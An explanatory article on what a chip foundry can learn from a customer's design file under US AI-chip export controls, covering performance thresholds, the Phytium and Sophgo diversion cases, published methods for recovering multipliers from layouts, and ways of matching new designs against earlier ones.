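# What a Chip Foundry Can Infer About the End Use of a Customer's Die

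## What a foundry is asked to judge

A semiconductor foundry manufactures chips designed by other companies. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Nvidia, AMD and Apple depend on it because they own no factories for their most advanced chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these rules, and it has asked foundries to help catch restricted chips before they leave the factory.

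A foundry can judge a die's end use only if it can tell what it is making and for whom. The customer may have reasons to hide both. It can understate the chip's performance, or place an order for a company that could not lawfully place its own. The foundry then has to rely on the evidence it has, which depends on its place in the supply chain.

### From designer to buyer

A chip begins as a written description of how a circuit should behave. The designer's software turns that description into a list of components and connections, and then into a layer-by-layer drawing of the shapes that will form them on silicon. The designer sends this drawing, called the design file, to the foundry, usually in a format known as GDSII. The foundry makes a set of masks from the file and uses them to print the layers one after another onto a silicon wafer. This takes some months and produces a wafer with many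 copies of the same circuit, each of which is called a die once it is cut out.

A bare die is of little use until it is packaged. A packaging company (called an "OSAT" in US rules, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) mounts one or more dies in a protective package, sometimes adds stacks of fast memory beside them, and tests the result. The finished part goes to the designer or directly to a buyer, such as a server maker, and then to whoever runs software on it.

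The designer knows the most about the chip, including the purpose of each block, the intended clock rate, the datasheet figures and, usually, who wants the product. The foundry has the design file, the exact area of the die, the number of wafers ordered, a customer's name and a delivery address. It also knows the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 16 nm) because it runs the process. The packaging company sees how many dies go into each package and whether the package also contains memory. Only the end user knows what the chip is being used for on a given day.

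When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) tightened its rules for foundries in January 2025, it acknowledged that contracts could prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to assess from the file anyway. It also noted that a customer can order a die that stays under the limits and then hire another company to build it into a package that exceeds them. The foundry can verify the process node immediately, but it has to communicate with the packaging company to confirm the transistor count of the finished part.

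Real supply chains are more complicated than this outline. TSMC, Samsung and Intel package chips as well as make them, and all three are on the US list of approved packaging companies. A design-services company may also handle the last stage of the design and place the order for the designer, so the foundry may have little direct contact with the designer.

Governments turned to foundries mainly because there are so few of them. Thousands of companies can design a chip, but every advanced design has to be made in one of a handful of factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security made foundries report on designers because, it said, a small group of manufacturers could help verify a much larger group of customers and packaging companies. Those factories also rely on US technology, software and tools, so US law can apply to chips made abroad.

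That position lets a foundry refuse an order but doesn't help it decide which orders to refuse. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, says that foundries had "faced substantial challenges" in detecting customers' false statements about performance. It cites the diversion of TSMC-made chips to the Chinese company Huawei, a case that centred on an order from the designer Sophgo.

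### Four different questions

A foundry asked whether a die is a restricted AI chip has to consider four separate questions: what the circuit does, how fast it is, who will use it, and what they will use it for. It can be sure of the answer to one and not know the answer to another.

What a circuit does follows from its transistors and wires. Once the masks exist, nobody can alter the layout without paying for new ones, and the foundry has the complete drawing in its possession. Getting from millions of shapes back to a function takes skill and time, but the information is there. (Field-programmable chips are an exception, since their owners configure the logic after manufacture.)

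A chip's layout only partly determines its speed. An analyst could in principle count the multiply-accumulate units in the layout. These circuits multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which is the basic step of AI computation. But the clock rate, the number of times a second those units run, also depends on voltage and cooling, and the designer chooses the rate at which to sell the part. The designer can also disable some of the units before sale, or put two dies in one package and roughly double the total speed.

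End use is harder still to judge. A chip that multiplies large tables of numbers quickly can train a language model, forecast the weather or simulate the air flowing around a missile. The layout may offer hints, such as video outputs that suggest a graphics card. But the owner decides what to run and can change that next year, and an engineer examining the die at the factory cannot discover a decision the owner has yet to make. A US rule on the use of exported chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also covers changes of use after the original export, even where the current holder took no part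 in the first sale.

The identity of the user leaves no mark on the silicon. Two dies from one wafer can be indistinguishable even if one is going to a hospital and the other to a weapons laboratory. But the foundry also has contracts, invoices and addresses, and it can compare a name with a government list in seconds. Of the four, the user's identity is the least connected to the silicon, but it may still be the easiest to check, provided the name on the order is the true one.

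US law uses separate rules for most of these judgments. The Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical properties, end-use controls such as the November 2026 rule apply to particular activities, and the Entity List names organizations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. The foundry has to comply with all of them using the same limited evidence.

### The performance thresholds

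Entry 3A090 is the central item on the Commerce Control List for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, gave the entry roughly its present form. By then the bureau had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

The entry is not confined to products sold as AI chips. It covers graphics processors, neural processors, vision processors, programmable logic and custom circuits alike, so a foundry that has correctly worked out the type of chip has not yet settled its legal status. That turns on a number, total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

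TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The 2 reflects the industry custom of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, or of the larger one if their sizes differ. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. The formula excludes the higher speed that designers often advertise for tables made up mostly of zeros, which the chip can skip.

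A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more meets the main threshold. A die with 100,000 multiply-accumulate units, each completing one 16-bit multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, performs 150 trillion of them a second at 1.5 GHz. Its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800, so it meets the threshold. At 1.4 GHz, the same die has a TPP of 4,480, which is below the threshold.

The rule is meant to prevent that manoeuvre by requiring the highest rate theoretically possible, but that rate is assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its product literature. A foundry that has counted every unit in the drawing still needs a clock rate, and the obvious source is the customer whose claim it is supposed to be checking.

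A limit on TPP alone would be easy to evade, because a buyer could use several small chips instead of one big one. The entry therefore has a second threshold, which combines a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies. Only dies made with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which in practice means those from the 16 nm generation and later. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the density threshold if its logic area is about 270 square millimetres or less. A designer who keeps a chip just below the main threshold of 4,800 needs a logic area of more than about 811 square millimetres, which is an enormous die, to avoid the second threshold.

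The main combinations look like this. The third row is a weaker tier of control that applies to fewer destinations.

| TPP | Performance density | If designed or marketed for data centres | If not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Controlled | Controlled, but eligible for certain licence exceptions |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Controlled | Outside the entry |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 (or from 1.6, if TPP is at least 2,400) | Controlled, weaker tier | Outside the entry |
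| Under 1,600 | Any | Outside the entry | Outside the entry |

The November 2026 rule changed which countries and customers the controls apply to. Morrison Foerster lists no change to these thresholds among the rule's provisions. The rule also uses TPP to measure whole data centres. Its limit for covered customers is 12 million TPP, equal to 2,500 chips each exactly at the 4,800 threshold.

### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

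The last two columns of the table contain a different kind of test, which depends on the chip's intended use. Below a TPP of 4,800, entry 3A090 applies only to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Two chips with the same speed, area and density could therefore have different legal positions because one company meant its chip for servers and the other for games consoles.

A die does not show whether the chip was designed or marketed for data centres. Marketing leaves evidence, such as brochures, price lists and sales presentations, but the designer writes all of it, and much of it appears after the foundry has done its work. Whether a chip was designed for data centres is even harder to establish, because it depends on what the designer intended. An engineer can argue from the layout that a chip would suit a data centre, but the same chip may also suit a car or a workstation,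 and a designer who intends one use can truthfully point to the features that serve another.

At 4,800 and above, the control applies whatever the chip's purpose, though purpose still affects whether an exporter can use certain licence exceptions. A statement about intent can take a chip out of the entry altogether only in the band from 1,600 to 4,800. Under the January 2025 rule, foundries must presume that an advanced chip is controlled and meant for data centres unless they can show otherwise by approved means. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm's note on the rule, says this presumption is important because of the exclusion for chips in the lower band.

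### Phytium: an ordinary processor with a military user

Nakashima and Shih reported in the Washington Post in April 2021 that a supercomputer at a secretive Chinese military facility was simulating the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles (*China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology*). The Chinese company Phytium had designed the supercomputer's processors, and TSMC had manufactured them in Taiwan.

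The fuller text, which the University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished, identifies the facility as the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC), which is run by a major general and has been under US trade restrictions since 1999. The evidence that CARDC used Phytium chips is stronger than the evidence that it used them for missile work. CARDC's own scientists reported in 2018 and 2019 papers that they had run calculations on Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series chips, but those papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. For the missile work, the reporters relied on former US officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous.

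However closely TSMC had studied the design files, it would have correctly concluded that the chips were general-purpose processors. Phytium sold microprocessors for servers, and the reporters observed that the same chips could power a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer. The chips' speed would not have revealed the end use either. The AI chip thresholds did not exist in 2021, and Phytium's chips would have been nowhere near them. At 64-bit precision, a TPP of 1,600 requires 25 trillion operations a second, while server processors of that period managed a few trillion at most. A supercomputer gets its power from linking thousands of such chips, which its builders do long after the foundry has shipped the wafers.

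TSMC had assurances about how the chips would be used. It dealt with Phytium through Alchip, a Taiwanese design-services company that handled the final stage of the design. Alchip's chief financial officer told the reporters that Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use, and had described its clients as civilians. TSMC's spokeswoman said the company was "not aware" of any product it had made that was destined for military use. Nothing in the report contradicts her, and TSMC could not have identified a military use from the dies.

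The records about Phytium's owners were more revealing. According to the University of Colorado Boulder text, a public government database listed the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin among Phytium's founders in 2014. A Chinese military university ran that centre, and the United States had placed both on its trade blacklist in 2015. A 2018 press release from Alchip mentioned work with "China's National Supercomputing Center". This information would have given a careful reader reason to doubt the signed assurance without opening a design file, though it doesn't prove what any particular batch of processors was for.

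The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) also added Phytium and six other Chinese organizations to the list, effective 8 April 2021. It gave the same reason for all seven, that they had procured US-origin items for activities supporting China's military actors, its military modernization or its weapons of mass destruction programmes. The notice does not mention any chip, performance level or computer at CARDC. It confirms that officials regarded Phytium as a military supplier, but it does not corroborate the Post's account of what the machine was calculating.

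TSMC then stopped taking new orders from Phytium but completed those already placed, according to an unnamed source quoted in *US-China tech war*, a South China Morning Post report by Feng and Pan. TSMC may not have been legally required to stop. The China Project's *Alibaba’s silicon chip in the age of hypersonic missiles* argues that US officials had not extended to Phytium the rule that brings foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction, and that TSMC stopped because it would look bad to make processors for weapons that China might use against Taiwan.

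## Reading the design file: from shapes to function

Phytium's design files could not have shown TSMC who would use the processors. A foundry has a better chance of telling whether a die is a restricted AI chip, because the legal thresholds depend on how much arithmetic the chip can do, and the design file contains all the circuits that do the arithmetic. But the file represents those circuits as billions of polygons, and working out which ones form multipliers takes software, skilled people and, in many cases, the customer's consent.

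### What the file contains

Calma introduced GDSII in 1978, and it is still the usual format for sending a chip to be made. A newer format, OASIS, holds the same kind of information. Rubin (1994), in *Computer Aids for VLSI Design*, describes GDSII record by record. A GDSII file is a library of named cells, and each cell can contain filled polygons, wires, text labels and references to other cells. A reference places a copy of a cell at a given point, rotated or mirrored if necessary. An array reference places a grid of copies and needs only the cell's name, the number of columns and rows, and three coordinates. A designer can therefore draw a memory cell once and place a million copies of it.

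Every shape has a layer number, but the file format doesn't define what the numbers mean. The same number can stand for a metal wire in one process and something different in another. A foundry knows what its numbers mean because it gives customers the list of definitions.

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes the design file as a geometric record of the finished layout. The file lacks almost everything that would explain the circuit. It does not include the designer's original description of the circuit's behaviour, in which a single line may tell the chip to multiply two numbers, or the netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. It also omits the intended clock rate and supply voltage.

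Cell names and text labels can hint at what a circuit does. Names can run to 32 characters, so a designer may have called a cell something like "MAC16", and labels can be much longer. But neither affects the manufactured chip. A designer can rename every cell before sending the file and receive exactly the same silicon, so a name is evidence only of what the designer chose to write. The format also has no field to show which cell is the complete chip, and Rubin remarks that the designer has to keep track of that.

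### What the foundry does with it

The foundry's routine work on the file is geometric. Its software runs design-rule checks, which compare the width of each shape and the gaps between shapes with the limits of the process. Wires that are too thin may break, and wires too close together may touch. The software also adds dummy shapes to empty regions so that polishing leaves the wafer flat.

Optical correction comes next. The features on an advanced chip are often smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so a sharp corner on the mask comes out rounded and a narrow line comes out short. The software distorts the shapes on the mask to compensate. It then cuts the result into simple pieces that a mask-writing machine can draw, and adds alignment marks around the dies.

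A foundry can do all of this without anyone on its staff knowing what the circuit is for. The checks would be the same for an AI accelerator and a television chip made on the same process.

A further check, called layout versus schematic, comes closer to the circuit's function. It extracts the transistors and connections from the drawing and compares them with the designer's netlist to confirm that the drawing matches the intended circuit. Designers normally run this check themselves before sending the file, but the foundry writes the rules that the checking software uses to recognize transistors made in its process. The foundry therefore already has the main tool for reading a customer's drawing.

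### From shapes to gates

Most people who reverse-engineer chips start with a finished part. They dissolve the package in acid, strip the die layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the wiring from thousands of images. *A survey of algorithmic methods in IC reverse engineering* (Azriel et al., 2021) describes a shorter route, which is insider access to the design database. A foundry has that access as part of its business. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee et al., 2025) treats a foundry's ability to extract the netlist directly from the GDSII file as a known threat.

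Rajarathnam, Lin and colleagues, in *ReGDS*, tested how much a foundry could recover in this way. They began with the layout-versus-schematic check, which needs a netlist to compare with the drawing. They did not want to assume that the foundry had the real one, so they supplied a dummy netlist containing a single inverter, the simplest logic gate. The comparison failed, as it was bound to, but the software had already written out every transistor in the layout and every connection between them. (The same output would give a foundry an exact transistor count, a quantity that later became important in US rules.)

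The next task was to group transistors into logic gates. The researchers treated the circuit as a graph in which each transistor is a point and each connection between two transistors is a line with a numerical weight:

- 32 if the two transistors' gate terminals, which switch them on and off, are joined.
- 8 for each link between a source or drain of one transistor and a source or drain of the other. These are the terminals through which current flows.
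- 2 if the source or drain of one transistor is joined to the gate terminal of the other.
- 1 more if each transistor has its source or drain tied to the silicon body beneath it.

A two-input NAND gate, one of the most common building blocks of digital logic, has four transistors. Five pairs of them are connected, with weights of 8, 8, 17, 33 and 40. The drawing does not show which way current flows, so the extraction software may confuse a transistor's source with its drain. This does not change the weights, which treat the two as interchangeable. The program searches the graph for patterns of weighted connections like this one, starting with the gates that designers use most, and removes each match before it looks for the next pattern.

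The gate-recognition program assigned every transistor to a gate in all 38 test circuits. The smallest circuit had 478 transistors. Recognizing the gates in the largest, a processor with 7.37 million transistors, took about 16 minutes on a four-core desktop computer. A separate program then confirmed that the recovered netlists did the same thing as the originals, although the researchers had to compare some of the largest circuits one part at a time.

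The tests used a commercial TSMC cell library for the 40 nm generation. A cell library is a set of ready-made gates from which a designer assembles a chip. Cells are much easier to recognize if the foundry supplied the library, because it can compare shapes in the customer's file with its own drawings, and one match identifies every copy of a cell. If the designer used another company's library, the foundry has to work out each kind of cell from its transistors. Rajarathnam and colleagues warn that recovery becomes very difficult without the technology library, but much of what they call the technology library is information about layers and devices, which a foundry always has for its own process.

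A large AI chip with 50 billion transistors has about 6,800 times as many as the largest test circuit. Running time in the tests grew roughly in proportion to the number of transistors, and at that rate the same desktop would need about 73 days to process the chip. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. One test circuit took three times as long as another with almost the same number of transistors, because its layout contained more large undivided blocks. The researchers also left open how the more complicated design rules of newer processes would affect the extraction of transistors.

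Even so, computing time is unlikely to stop a foundry from analysing a design file. It already runs optical correction on large computer clusters, and Trippel and colleagues put the usual manufacturing turnaround at three months, so it can analyse the file while the wafers are in production.

### From gates to multipliers

A netlist of billions of gates is accurate but nearly unreadable. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, 77 of them about making sense of netlists. In the work it describes, analysts first divide the gates into groups and work out what each group does. They can then reconstruct the algorithm the groups carry out together and, finally, interpret it in the setting where the chip operates.

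Programs use several clues to form the groups. Gates inside one functional block tend to connect more to each other than to the rest of the chip. The bits of a single number usually go through the same calculation, so the logic around each bit looks similar, and one signal often controls all the bits. Related gates also tend to lie close together, because long wires are slow. A foundry can read the gates' positions from the drawing, which an analyst who has only a netlist cannot do.

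Arithmetic circuits have a recognizable structure. A half adder, which adds two bits, uses an XOR gate for the sum and an AND gate for the carry. A straightforward 16-bit multiplier combines each bit of one number with each bit of the other, which takes 256 AND gates, and then adds the results in rows or trees of adders. A program can look for the XOR patterns and the chains of carries. It can also find the order of the input bits, since the lowest bits of a number affect many output bits and the highest affect few.

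Once an analyst suspects that a block is a multiplier, software can often prove it. The software compares the block with a reference multiplier and searches for an input that gives different outputs. If no such input exists, the block is a multiplier. These proofs can be slow for heavily optimized multipliers, and several groups work almost entirely on this problem.

Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues developed algorithms that automatically identify components such as register files, counters, adders and subtractors in an unstructured netlist. More recent work relies heavily on graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models for data consisting of points and links. The network starts with a few numbers describing each gate, then updates them over several rounds using the numbers of neighbouring gates, so that each gate's description comes to reflect a wider part of the circuit.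 Researchers train the network on circuits they already understand and apply it to others.

*Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022) reports that one such program, GNN-RE, assigned more than 80% of gates to the right kind of sub-circuit, such as a multiplier, an adder or a block of control logic. Other programs have narrower aims. *RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) looks for the registers that hold a circuit's control state. *ReVEAL* (2025) goes beyond finding adders to infer which multiplier design the circuit's designers chose, which helps with the proofs described above. *AppGNN* (2022) deals with arithmetic circuits that designers have simplified to give approximate answers.

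The test circuits are tiny compared with a large die. *AppGNN* lists the data sets it reused from GNN-RE, and the largest has 51,472 gates across 19 circuits, or about 2,700 per circuit. A 50-billion-transistor die made entirely of logic, at five transistors per gate, would have 10 billion gates, nearly 200,000 times as many as that whole data set.

Besides size, the way GNN-RE was tested is a reason to be careful with the 80% figure. Karadağ and colleagues point out that the tests used netlists in which the design software had not merged logic across the boundaries between blocks. Commercial design software routinely merges this logic to save area, which makes the boundaries harder for the program to find. Other researchers test their methods on netlists that contain only arithmetic, where there is little else a program could mistake for a multiplier.

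Independent confirmation is also scarce. Karadağ and colleagues tried to repeat the results of 18 papers that had published working tools, and succeeded with seven. The eleven failures include GNN-RE, *AppGNN* and the gate-recovery program of Rajarathnam and colleagues. The tools ran, but the attempts failed mostly because material needed to repeat the tests, such as the original netlists, was missing. The failures therefore leave the published figures unconfirmed but don't show that they are wrong.

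Some of the survey's more pessimistic findings do not apply to a foundry. Nearly all methods assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic for someone working from photographs of a damaged die but reasonable for someone with the original design file. Academic work on physical chips mostly covers the 180 nm to 28 nm generations, and only four papers deal with the non-planar transistors used in AI chips today. Newer chips are studied less because very small structures are hard to strip and photograph, which a foundry does not need to do.

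The later stages remain largely manual. *CRESS* (2026) describes functional reverse engineering as exploratory and strongly dependent on what the analyst wants to know, and describes complete reconstruction of a circuit's function as its most demanding result. Karadağ and colleagues found that only human experts had so far interpreted a recovered algorithm in its operational context. Language models may reduce the labour. *RTLREX* (2026), for example, uses one to guide the recovery of a high-level design description from a circuit.

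A foundry checking for AI chips needs to find only the number of multiply-accumulate units and the sizes of the numbers they handle. This is a much smaller task than understanding the whole chip, because the foundry does not have to know which algorithm the chip runs or how its memory controller works.

### Repeated arrays, memory and licensed blocks

An AI accelerator does the same simple calculation many times at once, so its designer usually lays out one block of multiply-accumulate units and repeats it across the die. In the file, this can appear as one cell with hundreds of references to it. If the cell contains 1,000 units and the file has 100 references to it, an analyst can count 100,000 units by examining only one block in detail.

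Existing methods can readily analyze a single multiplier. Rajarathnam and colleagues tested their program on circuits including c6288, a standard benchmark 16-bit multiplier with 8,942 transistors, and it recovered that circuit's gates in 0.36 seconds. At that size, 100,000 multipliers would use about 900 million transistors. That is a small part of a die with tens of billions, but the multipliers would still stand out because they are identical.

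Repetition also makes GNN-RE's 80% accuracy less of a problem. Mislabeling up to one gate in five would be serious for someone who needed a complete account of the circuit, but here the program only has to point to likely multipliers. An engineer can prove that one of them is a multiplier, then find the copies with ordinary pattern matching. This works less well if the designer's software optimized each copy separately, or if the designer deliberately made the copies look different.

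Graphics processors and chips for mobile base stations, radar and video also have arrays of multipliers, so an array does not prove that a chip is for AI. But the size of the array is close to what the TPP threshold measures.

Memory is even easier to find. On-chip memory consists of large grids of identical cells, usually with six transistors per bit. The foundry generally designs these cells itself because they have to be smaller than its normal rules allow. Its software can search for them and multiply columns by rows to calculate the memory's capacity and its share of the die's area. AI accelerators tend to have a lot of memory close to the arithmetic, since fetching numbers from outside the die is slow. But server processors also have large caches and network switches have large buffers, so a high share of memory is evidence of an accelerator only if the die also has a large array of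 multipliers, preferably with the memory distributed among them.

Designers also buy ready-made blocks from other companies, such as the circuits that connect a chip to external memory or to a server's main board. Suppliers often put a text label, called an IP tag, in the block's layout to give their name, the product and the version. A foundry can read these tags automatically, which helps suppliers collect royalties. A tag usually identifies a block more quickly and precisely than an analysis of its gates could. But text in a GDSII file is only documentation, and a designer can delete it without affecting the chip, so a missing tag is no evidence that the block is absent.

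Blocks that the foundry inserts itself are stronger evidence. Some suppliers withhold their full drawings from designers, and foundries do the same with some of their own cells. The designer then works with an outline that shows only the block's size and connection points. The foundry replaces this outline with the real shapes before making the masks, a step known as IP merging. The foundry therefore knows exactly what the block is, and a designer cannot use the block without revealing it.

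Both methods work best for the standard parts of a chip. They can show that a die has a fast link to other processors or an interface for high-bandwidth memory. They are less useful for the multiply-accumulate array, which seldom comes with a supplier's tag because it is usually the designer's own work and the main thing that distinguishes the product from its competitors.

### From a count of units to a TPP

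Take again the die with 100,000 16-bit multiply-accumulate units, which reaches the main threshold of 4,800 at 1.5 GHz. Once a foundry has counted the units in the design file, the TPP formula has only one unknown left, the clock rate in gigahertz:

TPP = 3,200 × clock rate

At 1 GHz, the same drawing has a TPP of 3,200.

A chip with a lower clock rate may still be controlled, because the thresholds for performance density then apply. The table shows how they would affect a data-centre chip with these 100,000 units. The areas are for the logic dies made on an advanced process.

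| Clock rate | TPP | Main control applies | Weaker tier applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GHz | 1,600 | Up to about 270 mm² | Above that, up to 500 mm² |
| 1.0 GHz | 3,200 | Up to about 540 mm² | Above that, up to 2,000 mm² |
| 1.4 GHz | 4,480 | Up to about 757 mm² | Above that, up to 2,800 mm² |
| 1.5 GHz | 4,800 | At any area | Not relevant |

Standard printing equipment can expose a die of at most about 858 square millimetres, so a single-die data-centre chip that runs these units at 1 GHz falls under one tier or the other, whatever its size. If the die is no larger than 500 square millimetres, the same is true at any clock rate from 0.5 GHz upwards, and 0.5 GHz is slow for a processor made on an advanced process. The foundry can therefore tell that one of the tiers applies to such a chip without knowing its exact clock rate, though it would need the rate to tell which one.

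The clock rate matters much more if the customer says the chip is not for data centres, because the entry then covers it only at 4,800 or above. A dishonest customer also has the most reason to understate the rate in this case.

A foundry can use the drawing to estimate a plausible range for the chip's highest possible clock rate. In each clock cycle, a signal has to leave one register, pass through the gates in between and reach the next. A foundry that has recovered the netlist can measure the wires, apply its own models of how fast its transistors switch, and calculate how long the slowest path takes. If that path takes 0.6 nanoseconds, the circuit cannot reliably run faster than about 1.67 GHz at the assumed voltage and temperature, unless the designer has allowed the path two cycles. Those allowances are in a separate file that the foundry does not normally receive.

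The bit length of the numbers is another source of error. Many units can handle several formats, and the format that gives the highest TPP is the one used for the rating. A 16-bit unit that can split into two 8-bit units has the same TPP in either mode, because it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. If it can split into four 8-bit units, the TPP doubles, and the chip in the example would reach 6,400 at 1 GHz. To find out which modes exist, an analyst has to understand both the multiplier and the control logic around it, which is harder to interpret. The count of units may also be too high, because it includes any spares that the designer will disable.

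A foundry could avoid much of this by cautiously assuming that every chip might run at 2 GHz. It would then question any die with 75,000 or more 16-bit units, the number that gives a TPP of 4,800 at that speed. Some of those chips would be outside the entry, such as one that has 80,000 units but runs at 1 GHz, for a TPP of 2,560, and is not for data centres. The foundry would therefore have to ask the customer for evidence, such as measurements from a sample, instead of relying on a written statement.

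### Impossible, costly or forbidden

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security offered no measurements to support its view that performance is hard to assess from a design file, and no example of a contract that forbids the analysis. Both obstacles are plausible, though one is technical and the other contractual.

The file does not contain the final clock rate, the number of working units or the number of dies in the package, because the designer and the packaging company can settle these later. If assessing performance means determining the finished product's exact TPP, the bureau understated the problem.

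A rough assessment is possible in principle, and the main obstacle is cost. Published methods can recover gates from a layout, recognize arithmetic and prove that a block is a multiplier. None of the studies described here carried out the whole sequence on a complete AI accelerator made on an advanced process, so a foundry would have to develop and test its own system. It would also need specialists that manufacturing does not require, and they would have to deal with false alarms under commercial deadlines. But telling a die with 100,000 multiply-accumulate units from one with 2,000 requires far less than a complete understanding of the design. In the same passage, the bureau accepted that a design file "would give greater clarity into an IC's ultimate usage and performance capabilities".

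A contract can forbid the foundry from analyzing a design file even when its engineers are able to do so. A customer with nothing to hide from export authorities may still have good reasons to want this restriction. A design file contains most of the value of a company that owns no factory, and the foundry that receives it may also work for that company's competitors. Rajarathnam and colleagues describe their own method as an insider attack by the foundry and present it as a warning about design theft.

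Azriel et al. note that the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 allows people to reverse-engineer commercial chips for educational purposes, with limits on how they use the results. This is of limited help to a foundry examining a customer's confidential file for an export check, because its position differs from that of a researcher who has bought a chip. The foundry's contract with the customer is likely to matter more than general law.

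A foundry could, however, ask customers for permission to run an automated count of repeated arithmetic blocks that reports only a total and does not show the layout to staff. Whether it needs permission would depend largely on the wording of existing agreements, because the foundry's software already has to process every shape in the file to make the masks, and the line between that processing and forbidden analysis is unclear. The first foundry to ask might lose customers to its rivals. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring all foundries to run the same check.

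The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to rely on process node and transistor count, and kept a general duty on foundries to run technical checks on some customers. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, retained the presumption that an advanced logic chip is controlled and left designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome it.

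## Comparing a new design with earlier ones: the Sophgo case

A foundry can recognize a circuit it has made before without working out what the circuit does. On 16 August 2022, two months before the first limits on AI chips, BIS (2022) advised foundries to consider screening incoming design files against their library of earlier ones for any that "approximate or match" the designs of a company on the Entity List. If a new customer's file is similar to a design that a listed company sent the foundry in the past, the advice treats it as a red flag (a warning sign that an exporter should look into before shipping).

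The check was meant to catch listed companies that order through someone else. A foundry that knows of such an arrangement should refuse the order or apply for a licence, and one way to find out is to notice that a new customer's design resembles one the foundry has seen before. BIS considered the check especially important for foundries outside the United States if the listed company was in Russia or Belarus, or if US rules on foreign-made products covered the chip or the company, as they did Huawei.

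BIS did not specify how alike two designs must be before one "approximates" the other, or how a foundry should compare them. A company with something to hide is unlikely to send an identical file, and each method of comparison copes with different changes:

| Method | Layout redrawn on the same node | Move to a new node | Reuse of some blocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| File checksum | No match | No match | No match |
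| Geometric checksums | Match only where shapes stay the same | No match | Match only if the blocks stay in the same place |
| Cell matching | Match for cells left intact | No match | Match |
| Floor-plan comparison | Often a match | Sometimes a match | Match if the blocks are large and distinctive |
| Circuit-graph comparison | Match | Probable match | Match if the software compares block by block |

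### Comparing files and shapes

A checksum is a short number that software calculates from every byte of a file. Identical files have identical checksums, so a foundry could check a new file against its whole library almost instantly. But with a cryptographic checksum such as SHA-256, changing a single bit gives a completely different result. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault (2018), in *Layout Database File Control*, explain why this makes ordinary checksums unsuitable for chip layouts. Two GDSII files can differ even when they describe the same silicon. Each file includes its creation date, so opening it in a design program and saving it again changes the checksum. The cells can come in any order. A designer can draw the same wire as a line with a width or as a polygon, and can list the polygon's corners from any starting point and in either direction. A file checksum would therefore catch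 a front customer only if it forwarded a listed company's file unchanged.

The thorough alternative is an exclusive-or (XOR) comparison. The software lays one drawing over the other and keeps only the areas that just one of them covers. If nothing remains, the two layouts are the same. Morey-Chaisemartin and Brault describe this as slow and expensive, and point out that it requires both files. A foundry has both, but it would have to repeat the comparison for every earlier design in its library.

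They propose a geometric checksum. Both work for XYALIS, a company that makes layout software, and a patent covers the scheme. The software first reduces each shape to a single standard description of its outline, so that the way the designer drew it doesn't matter. It then divides the chip into windows and calculates a checksum for each window on each layer. A 600-square-millimetre die with 60 layers and windows one millimetre square would have 36,000 checksums. If the designer later rewired a tenth of the die on five layers, 300 checksums would change and more than 99% would still match.

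Moving the design by a few nanometres relative to the windows would change the contents of almost all of them, though. The scheme is meant to confirm that a layout is unchanged, which is easier than recognizing one that somebody has deliberately altered.

Cell matching avoids the problem of position because the software measures where each shape sits relative to the corner of its cell. It then looks for the same cell anywhere in the earlier designs, including rotated and mirrored copies. If a designer has merged all the cells into one large drawing, the software has to find the repeated patterns itself. Analysts who work from photographs of chips already do something similar. Karadağ and colleagues describe programs that compare parts of an image with a library of reference patterns, and others that build the library by finding patterns that recur.

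Comparing designs by their cells produces too many matches. Two unrelated customers who use the foundry's cell library on the same process will share hundreds of cells, and they may also have licensed the same memory interface. A match is informative only if the cell is rare. The foundry can use its own records to count how many customers have used each cell, then give little weight to common cells and a lot to a multiplier that has appeared in only one customer's designs.

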